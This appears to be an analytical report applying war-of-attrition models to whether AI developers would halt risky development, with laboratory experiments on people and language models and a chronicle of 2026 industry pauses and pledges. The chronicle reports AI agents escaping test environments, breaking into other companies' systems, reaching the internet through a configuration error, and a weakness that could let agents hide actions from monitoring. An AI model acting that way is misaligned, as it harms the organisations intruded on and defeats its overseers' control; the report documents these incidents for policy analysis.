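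Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator working inside the company. The case may be stronger than their model suggests, because they assume a system creates no risk before deployment, yet they cite an assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

### Which discount rate to use

Impatience can have a large effect when the standoff pays better than halting. The results below (own arithmetic) again use the slow path of risk, on which the hazard rate rises by 0.01 a year, and keep incomes at 0.2 during the standoff and 0.05 afterwards. The highest cost of catastrophe beyond lost income is still 1.

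| Discount rate a year | Years before anyone halts | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3 | 9% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 25% |
| 15% | 11.3 | 47% |
| 50% | 13.6 | 61% |

There is some evidence on what rate to use for companies. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) collects the rates that large companies mention in conference calls with analysts, covering about 3,000 firms in 20 countries. On average, firms require a return on new projects that is 3 percentage points above their cost of capital, which is what they must pay lenders and shareholders for money. In the United States the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a set of slides on the same research, quotes the software company Intuit, which required 15 per cent in 2014 when its cost of capital was about 9 or 9.5 per cent.

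These figures suggest a rate of perhaps 10 to 15 per cent for an established company, but they describe investment decisions, and a board deciding whether to halt a dangerous product may use a different rate. Required returns may also include an allowance for risk. If part of that allowance is for a catastrophe, adding λ counts that risk twice.

One might expect a stock market listing to make a developer less patient. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times described shareholder pressure to profit from the technology, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that critics thought the listing would test the company's commitment to safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue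 target.

Anthropic's share price, however, suggests that its investors are patient. The market valued the company at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, more than 500 times its annualized adjusted operating income for the first half of the year. Investors who pay that much are counting on profits many years away, which a catastrophe would destroy. Impatience is more likely to come from managers who have to meet the next quarter's target. Gormsen and Huber also find that most firms change their required returns less than once in five years, so a listing may have little immediate effect on a company's official required return, even if it changes the board's attitude.

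A state can be more patient than a company, although its leaders may think no further than the next election. States often have to choose how long to pause, and Gan points out that this choice depends on how much they lose by waiting as well as on the risk. In Gan's simulation, lengthening a joint pause from two years to three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 7 to 2.3 per cent, and a fourth year lowers it only to 1.5. Suppose that a pause only postpones the benefits of AI, that a catastrophe destroys them, and that the countries can pause for any whole number of years from zero to four. The best choice is then three years at a discount rate of 1 per cent and one year at 50 per cent. At 5 per cent, two and three years are almost equally good (own arithmetic).

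Some people expect the contest to be decided within a few years, and it is tempting to treat this belief as a high discount rate. Suppose that something outside the standoff, such as a technical breakthrough, settles it at a rate of s per year and leaves a firm that is still running with an expected value of E. The condition for halting becomes

h·v + π + s(E − L) = λ(L + c) + rL

If the firm expects nothing from that moment, E is zero and s has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If it expects to be exactly as well off as if it had halted, s has no effect. But a developer that expects a breakthrough usually hopes to be the one that makes it. In the example with v = 4, suppose the contest is likely to be settled in about two years, so s is 0.5, and each firm still running has an even chance of the prize. E then exceeds L by 2, and even the most fearful firm keeps going until the hazard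 rate reaches 0.575 a year, compared with 0.075 before. A firm that doesn't discount future profits at all may still refuse to halt, because it would give up its chance at the prize shortly before the contest is likely to be settled.

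## How people and language models behave in experiments

The standoff models predict that the more fearful party gives way first, and they predict how long it takes to do so. Economists have tested both predictions in laboratory wars of attrition, where each second of waiting costs money rather than risking a disaster.

### Paying to outlast a rival

For *Less fighting than expected* (2008), Hörisch and Kirchkamp ran 22 sessions with 282 subjects at the University of Mannheim. In the main version, two players competed for a prize of 100 points, worth half a euro. Both paid for every second they stayed in, and the first to quit by pressing a button lost the prize. Each player knew their own cost per second but only the range of their rival's, for example 2.2 to 4.4 points. In the equilibrium where both players follow the same rule, a player with a cost of 4 quits after about 5 seconds, one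 with a cost of 3.3 after 18, and one with a cost of 2.5 after 65 (calculated for this report from their formula).

Players with higher costs quit sooner, as predicted, but most people gave up too early. In the sessions with that range of costs, they held out about 18 per cent less than in equilibrium, with a margin of error from 6 to 30 per cent. If AI developers did the same in the original worked example, the chance of disaster before a halt would fall from 40 to 36 per cent (own arithmetic).

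Players behaved the same way when they met a new rival every round, so they were not quietly cooperating with a familiar partner. They also didn't move closer to the prediction with practice. When players typed in their limit beforehand instead of watching a clock, the shortfall was only 8 per cent and could have been chance. Aversion to risk would make people quit early in both versions, since holding out is a gamble and the two-player versions are the same game in theory. Hörisch and Kirchkamp do not know why people would quit sooner with a clock running, and the two estimates are close enough that the difference may be noise.

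Most earlier experiments had found the opposite, that people usually spend too much in contests where everyone pays their full bid, win or lose. Developers might therefore overspend in a race to build a system and still give way early in a standoff over halting it.

### Leaving a crowded market

Oprea and colleagues tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of market exit with private costs. They ran 16 sessions with 190 subjects at two American universities. Each round had a 1 per cent chance of ending every second, which took the place of discounting. (They count 3,800 wars of attrition, but 190 people playing 20 rounds in pairs make 1,900, so the larger figure probably counts each contest once per player.)

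The analysis covered the last ten rounds of each session, leaving out rounds that ended before the predicted exit. The higher-cost player left first in 76 per cent of pairs and the lower-cost player in 18 per cent. In the other 6 per cent, the round ended with both still in the market. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first almost every time. Mistakes were common only when the costs were similar, which is when it matters least who leaves.

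The timing was also close to the prediction. Half of the exits came before the equilibrium time and half after, and most typical exit times would have given a player more than 95 per cent of the best possible payoff.

The experiment also tested how people respond to a rival who might never give way. Players earned 100 per second while sharing the market, so a player whose cost was below 100 had no reason to leave. In half the sessions, costs ranged from 95 to 405, and about 2 per cent of players were in this position. In the other half, costs ranged from 40 to 460, and about 14 per cent were. The model predicts that a player with a cost of 250 will leave after 30 seconds in the first group of sessions and after 23 seconds in the second (own arithmetic). People did leave sooner when more players had no reason to leave.

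Half of the sessions described the cost of staying as a loss, and the other half described it as outside income a player gave up. The wording made no clear difference to when people left. It may matter more to a developer's board, which has far more at stake than the $15 or so these subjects earned on average.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp's game has many equilibria, while Oprea and colleagues' has only one because a rival might never leave. This difference may explain why Hörisch and Kirchkamp's players strayed further from the prediction than Oprea and colleagues' did, but neither experiment tests this.

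People seem to follow the model less closely when it predicts an immediate concession. Oprea and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, in which three players knew one another's costs and one of them had to volunteer for the good of all. In equilibrium, a particular player volunteers at once, but in the experiment that player volunteered only 41 per cent of the time. A developer that everyone considers the most fearful may therefore not halt as promptly as the theory predicts.

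These experiments also provide little evidence about the players who would hold out longest. A contest ends when one player leaves, so nobody sees how long the other would have stayed. Oprea and colleagues could estimate exit times only for roughly the upper two thirds of costs. In a standoff, the players with the lowest costs are the most likely to hold out until disaster.

### An AI race with safe and unsafe steps

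*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a different game, with human players. Two players act as companies developing a technology, and in each round they choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Two Safe players earn 1 point each per round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

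The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

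The table gives one player's expected points, calculated for this report, for three pairs of strategies. In the last column, the rival always chooses Unsafe, while the player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Copying an Unsafe rival after a Safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 16.6 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 16.6 |
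| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 16.6 |

A player whose rival always chooses Unsafe benefits from doing the same when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the player does better to stay half a step behind, because the rival then wins the race and takes all the risk. The paper compares four simple strategies, which are to always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival, or start Unsafe and then copy the rival. At the two lower risks, the equilibrium strategies are to always choose Unsafe or to start Unsafe and then copy. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy, so both stay Safe throughout.

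### What people chose

The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 completed the race. The table compares their choices with the predictions of a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The predictions are the ones *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives for its main setting.

| Maximum risk | Predicted share of Unsafe choices | People's share after the first round |
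|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People chose Unsafe about as often at a 90 per cent risk as at 60 per cent, although the model predicted a sharp fall between the two. The experimenters had registered this comparison in advance. They added a 10 per cent group after seeing the results, and people in that group chose Unsafe slightly more often than those at the two higher risks. A version of the model with much more random behaviour fits the data better.

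A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players may not have been reacting to that one move, since both players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, players with larger leads chose Unsafe slightly more often. The experimenters looked for a link between lead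 and risk-taking only after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game and compared seven of them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22, Claude Opus 5 at 33 and GPT-5.4-nano at 54 per cent.

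Individual people differed far more than repeated runs of most models did. When Pham and colleagues compared all the races with eleven common patterns of play, the human players showed every pattern, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly Safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns, so a model with a human-like average may not be a good stand-in for people.

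Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent. It chose Unsafe in one third of cases overall, so it probably also chose Safe at 60 per cent. At that risk, the theory predicts that players will choose Unsafe, even though two Safe players earn more than twice as much as two Unsafe ones. Each model played against a copy of itself, which may have made it easier for both players to choose Safe than it was for two strangers.

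The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in any position. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano instead chose Unsafe more often when it was leading (63 per cent) than when it was last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal may occur only because companies that choose Unsafe more often tend to get ahead.

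The wording of the prompt affected choices much more than position did. Replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the most risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer's own AI system could therefore give very different advice about a standoff depending on how someone described the company to it.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. Its choices could also change when the experimenters replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q.

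### Why the race is not a standoff

Unlike firms in the simplest standoff, players in this race choose how much risk they run, and neither can end the danger by halting, because switching to Safe limits only a player's own risk.

The setback also affects only players who win or tie, so a player who loses the race avoids the risk entirely. A developer in a standoff cannot avoid the risk entirely by losing.

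Neither player has private information about how much they would lose in a setback. A setback wipes out a player's earnings from the race, and both players can see those earnings and each other's accumulated risk. A player who keeps choosing Unsafe therefore reveals nothing about how much they stand to lose. The closest thing to private information was each player's attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand by having them choose among six gambles, but this did not predict who chose Unsafe.

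The race is better evidence about developers that adjust their speed in response to each other, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, than about who would halt first.

### An experiment that would test the concession model

Researchers could run a direct test by adapting Oprea and colleagues' design so that the random end of a round is a disaster. For example, each player starts with $10 and privately learns how much of it they would lose in a disaster, with every amount from $0 to $10 equally likely. Either player can halt at any time. The one who halts keeps the $10, and the other gains another $10. Until someone halts, there is a 2 per cent chance of disaster every second.

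In the original worked example, converted to dollars, a player who would lose $8 should halt after about 12 seconds, one who would lose $5 after 50 seconds, and one who would lose $2.50 after 150 seconds. Players should also know that their rival may occasionally be a computer that never halts. That would rule out equilibria in which one side yields by custom, and would change the predictions only slightly if the chance of facing the computer were small.

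The experimenters could then change one feature at a time. The table compares the model's predictions with what would happen if people ignored the change and halted at the same times as before (own arithmetic).

| Change to the game | Chance of disaster before a halt, by the model | If people halt at the same times as before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Twice the hazard rate | 40% | 55% |
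| Half the prize | 27% | 40% |
| Three times the prize | 64% | 40% |
| A 50% chance of disaster even after a halt | 55% | 40% |

Doubling the hazard rate would test the neutrality result. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 40 per cent from one of 55 per cent would take about 170 independent contests in each version, and more if the same people played repeatedly. Comparing halting times would give a clearer answer from fewer contests, because luck affects them less.

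The experimenters could record more halting times by letting each pair keep playing without knowing whether disaster had happened, and telling them afterwards. This wouldn't change the best plan, because a decision to halt matters only if disaster has not yet happened. Some sessions should also ask players to commit to a halting time beforehand, which would show how long the boldest players were prepared to wait. Hörisch and Kirchkamp's results are a reason to run both versions, since people may behave differently when they can watch the danger build up.

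Losing $10 does not represent a catastrophe well. A further version could have the disaster also cancel a donation to charity, so that each player's loss would depend partly on how much they cared about other people. The experimenters would then have to measure that concern separately, and could check whether the players who cared most halted first.

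## What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies rarely stop everything at once, unlike a player in a laboratory standoff, who concedes by pressing a button. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work and continued the rest, while executives across the industry talked about slowing down together.

A halt is a concession if it gives an advantage to rivals that continue. It is a pause for repairs if the developer stops to fix its own systems and restarts when it is satisfied with them, whatever its rivals do. A conditional offer commits a developer to halt only if a condition is met, usually that the others halt too. A developer can also call for an outside party, such as a government, to impose a halt on everyone.

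| Date in 2026 | Event | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic narrows its promise to delay dangerous models | Conditional offer |
| June | Anthropic says it would expect to pause if others verifiably did | Conditional offer |
| June | OpenAI's leaders want an international body that could slow development | Call for an outside party |
| July | Employees of several developers publish a joint letter | Call for an outside party |
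| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training after its agents break into other companies | Pause for repairs |
| 11 and 12 September | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say they favour a slower pace | Conditional offer |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again and resumes on 1 October | Pause for repairs |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model | Between a repair and a concession |
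| 30 November | Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits for the whole industry | Call for an outside party (Anthropic), shared standards (OpenAI) |

The categories overlap, because a developer that stops for repairs also loses ground while it is stopped.

### Promises with conditions

In February, Anthropic revised its policy on when to hold back a dangerous model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, in which Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

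A developer with a long lead can halt for a while and still be ahead when it resumes, so a promise to halt under those conditions is easy to keep. Anthropic's promise lapses once a halt would begin to give a rival the advantage, which means the company did not promise to concede. The policy resembles the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the leading firm waits while the trailing firm races. But it depends on Anthropic's beliefs about its own lead, which outsiders can't check.

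Around the same time, a dispute with the American military showed how quickly a rival can take the business a developer gives up. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hours later, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart. This suggests that a firm that gives way may get more than the 0 it receives in the simplest model of a standoff, although Anthropic's refusal wasn't a move in one, since it could not have ended any shared danger.

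In its conditional statement in June, Anthropic also argued against pausing alone. According to Fudan University's summary, a laboratory that halted alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. This amounts to a claim that q, the chance of disaster after one firm halts, is high, which weakens the case for conceding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not offer to pause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, they wanted an international body that could slow development if necessary.

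The American government was already holding products back. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks. Officials' concerns also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. When a government forces a developer to halt, the halt is not evidence of how much the developer fears a catastrophe.

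### The July letter

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

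The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later, with a third party to support it. By that account, the letter asked for an outside party to prepare for a halt rather than impose one.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge could be enough in a trust game, but it would help less in a standoff, where a firm that knows its rivals would welcome a joint halt still does not know which of them would halt first. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing mechanisms for coordination before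 the government became involved.

### OpenAI's two pauses

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that it had immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It added that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

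OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as saying it needed the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

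OpenAI determined that Astra, a new model it was preparing, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it began rewriting its main safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released Astra in early September.

These events are consistent with OpenAI pausing to make repairs. It had suffered a breach, it named the faults it was fixing, and it made the restart conditional on meeting its own standards. OpenAI complained about the pause's downsides, but any pause has downsides, so they do not make this one a concession.

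The second pause, which is harder to classify, came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments so that OpenAI could find the remaining flaws. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, so the pause lasted a month at most.

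OpenAI later said that this pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If its rivals kept training their models throughout, the pause gave them an advantage. But OpenAI never suggested it was giving up the contest, and it ended the pause as soon as it was satisfied with its own defences.

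On 22 October, two groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found at OpenAI earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The September pledges

Pachocki wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported this alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". It also quoted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the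 Chinese won't pause." The companies were thus appealing to a government that saw itself as caught in a similar contest with China.

On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

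1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Governments seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own. The other two steps depend on rivals, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. He also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, so he was proposing a way to avoid the loss that a concession would involve.

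Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it was worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

OpenAI also matched the commitment on evaluators. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer acting and another following, though neither had to stop anything. Even this relatively easy step became harder when the companies carried it out. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies for the commitment but found that neither had given evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because they had intellectual property to protect.

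### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

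It is reasonable to call this a concession because Anthropic acted alone, with no breach to repair, while its rivals were free to continue. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month gap.

But Anthropic kept competing during the delay. It continued to sell its existing models and run smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic voluntarily accepted a competitive loss and intended to use the delay to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, much as OpenAI had used its pauses to fix its own systems. Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier,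 Part 2*.

Anthropic bars each newly trained model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will therefore accept a short delay alone, but wants a longer one if its rivals must wait too. That fits the second preference that defines a standoff, which is to halt alone rather than have nobody halt, but only for a very short halt. The 14 days may instead be a trial, since Amodei expects the period may grow.

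Other companies made statements on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and having developers prove their safeguards at each stage. They promised to publish their progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Publishing these figures could shorten the time a developer has to build a secret lead, although Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' Chinese edition. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI did not say what the government's role should be or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

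Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, noted that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws or real enforcement. The companies had signed an accord at the White House in September, but it was voluntary.

### Who moved first, and who followed

The theory predicts that the developer that fears catastrophe most, relative to what it stands to gain, will halt first. OpenAI was the first to stop training in the summer, but its agents had just broken into other companies, which probably explains why it stopped first. Anthropic's November delay is a better test because no incident forced it. Anthropic's executives have warned of catastrophe for years, so the delay fits the prediction.

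The six-week delay could be a sign of confidence as easily as fear. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* predicts that the leader slows down first, and Anthropic's February policy also ties its delays to having a lead. A firm with a comfortable lead can wait six weeks even if it is no more afraid than its rivals. Nobody outside the companies knows which of them has the most capable internal model, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

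There is little evidence that rivals sped up when one developer stopped. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports that Google had released four models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October. All four came out before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so they can't have been a response to it. Google's support for a slower pace in September did not stop it from releasing them.

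There is little sign that rivals followed. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, when all drivers must slow down and none may overtake. He noted that no formal agreement existed, and OpenAI released Astra within a few weeks. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay by proposing shared limits but did not announce a matching delay. Only days had passed, however, and changing a training schedule takes much longer than announcing a position.

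### What incidents and statements changed

The Hugging Face breach clearly changed what OpenAI did, and it also changed what other developers said. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the breach and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He urged every company to act as if the breach had happened to it. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

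In the earlier model of public news about the hazard, an accident at either firm makes both more likely to halt. In 2026, the companies responded less evenly. OpenAI stopped training within days or weeks, whereas Anthropic did not delay its next model until four months later, and Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. This may be partly because a company that has an accident learns about specific faults in its own systems, while its rivals learn only that such faults are possible.

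The public statements showed very little about how determined each company was. A firm that fears the risk can make the same conditional offer as one that doesn't, so an observer can't tell them apart when four competitors endorse the same idea within nine hours. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, suggested looking at lobbying instead, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. The audits would have burdened the company immediately, though a firm could also oppose a bill because it was badly written.

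The companies' openness about their fears is harder to explain, because in the simplest model a developer that admits fear encourages its rivals to wait. Recruitment may be one reason to admit it anyway. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. If caution attracts good staff, a developer benefits from showing it even if it is no more frightened than its rivals.

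Amodei also rejects the idea that AI development means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks developers' choices determine the size of the risk. On this view, delay helps only if developers use the time well, and a rough calculation supports him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Spread evenly, 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, or 0.12 per cent in six weeks (own arithmetic). Waiting six weeks would by itself only postpone a risk of that size, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from safer models afterwards.

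### Other reasons to stop

A developer that had no fear of a shared catastrophe might still have taken many of the same steps.

OpenAI had legal reasons to pause. Its agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

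Anthropic had commercial reasons to improve its security. The computing clusters it built for its most sensitive models make it harder for hackers to steal the models or the methods behind them, which a company would pay to protect even if they were harmless.

Public relations could explain the timing of Amodei's second essay, which he published 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. UA.News' Chinese edition reports that the shares rose 16 per cent on the day. The rise does not show what investors thought of the delay, because a broker also began recommending the shares that day and they joined a widely followed index.

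The delay may also have suited Anthropic's product schedule or its budget. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down helps the laboratories because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Companies that race less can show investors a clearer path to profit. Jensen Huang disagrees with calls to slow down, and his company, Nvidia, sells chips for training AI and would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models.

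Self-interest could explain the calls for regulation too. David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to keep competitors out. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but developers of small, specialized models could not. In October a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress gave critics another argument. An Anthropic lobbyist promised changes, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok answered such criticism by arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching the AI debate and mostly distrusts the companies.

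Regulatory capture is a plausible motive for asking Congress to act, but it does not explain why a company would delay its own model when no law required it. Legal exposure explains OpenAI's pauses better than it explains Anthropic's delay. The share listing could explain the date of Amodei's essay, but not OpenAI's conduct in July. Several of these motives could have operated at once.

### Why the companies' fears remain hidden

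If a pause costs a developer D and lowers the chance of catastrophe by x, it is worthwhile when x·c is greater than D, where c is what a catastrophe would cost the developer. If a pause costs $1 billion and the developer thinks it lowers the risk by one percentage point, c must be at least $100 billion for the pause to be worthwhile. If the developer expects a reduction of ten points, c need only be $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have published neither their losses from pausing nor the reduction in risk they expected. This minimum no longer applies if the pause recovered its cost in some other way, for instance by preventing a lawsuit.

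A true concession would be nearly as hard to interpret. In the original worked example, a firm that halts when the accumulated hazard is H has a cost of v/(v + H), on a scale from 0 to 1. The table applies this formula to a firm that halts ten months into a standoff, using this report's own arithmetic.

| Hazard rate a month | Firm's cost if the prize is 1 | Firm's cost if the prize is 3 |
|---|---|---|
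| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With a prize of 1, the same halt could come from a firm more fearful than 90% of other firms or from one less fearful than two-thirds of them, depending on the hazard rate. Estimates of that rate for AI vary at least enough to allow both. An observer would also have to choose a start date for the standoff, and none is obvious.

How strongly a delay suggests that a company is fearful depends on how likely a calm company would be to delay too. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be fearful or calm, and that a fearful company has a 60 per cent chance of delaying a model in a given year. If a calm company has a 30 per cent chance of doing so for other reasons, one delay raises the probability that Anthropic is fearful from 50 to 67 per cent. If a calm company's chance is 50 per cent, the probability rises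 only to 55 per cent. More events would help only if they were independent. OpenAI's two pauses add less than two independent observations would, because both followed escapes by its agents, and the company was still reviewing its security after the first escape when the second occurred.

Even Anthropic may not know for some time how much it lost by delaying. UA.News' Chinese edition cites a forecast that if the delay continued past January, its effects might appear in the second half of 2027.
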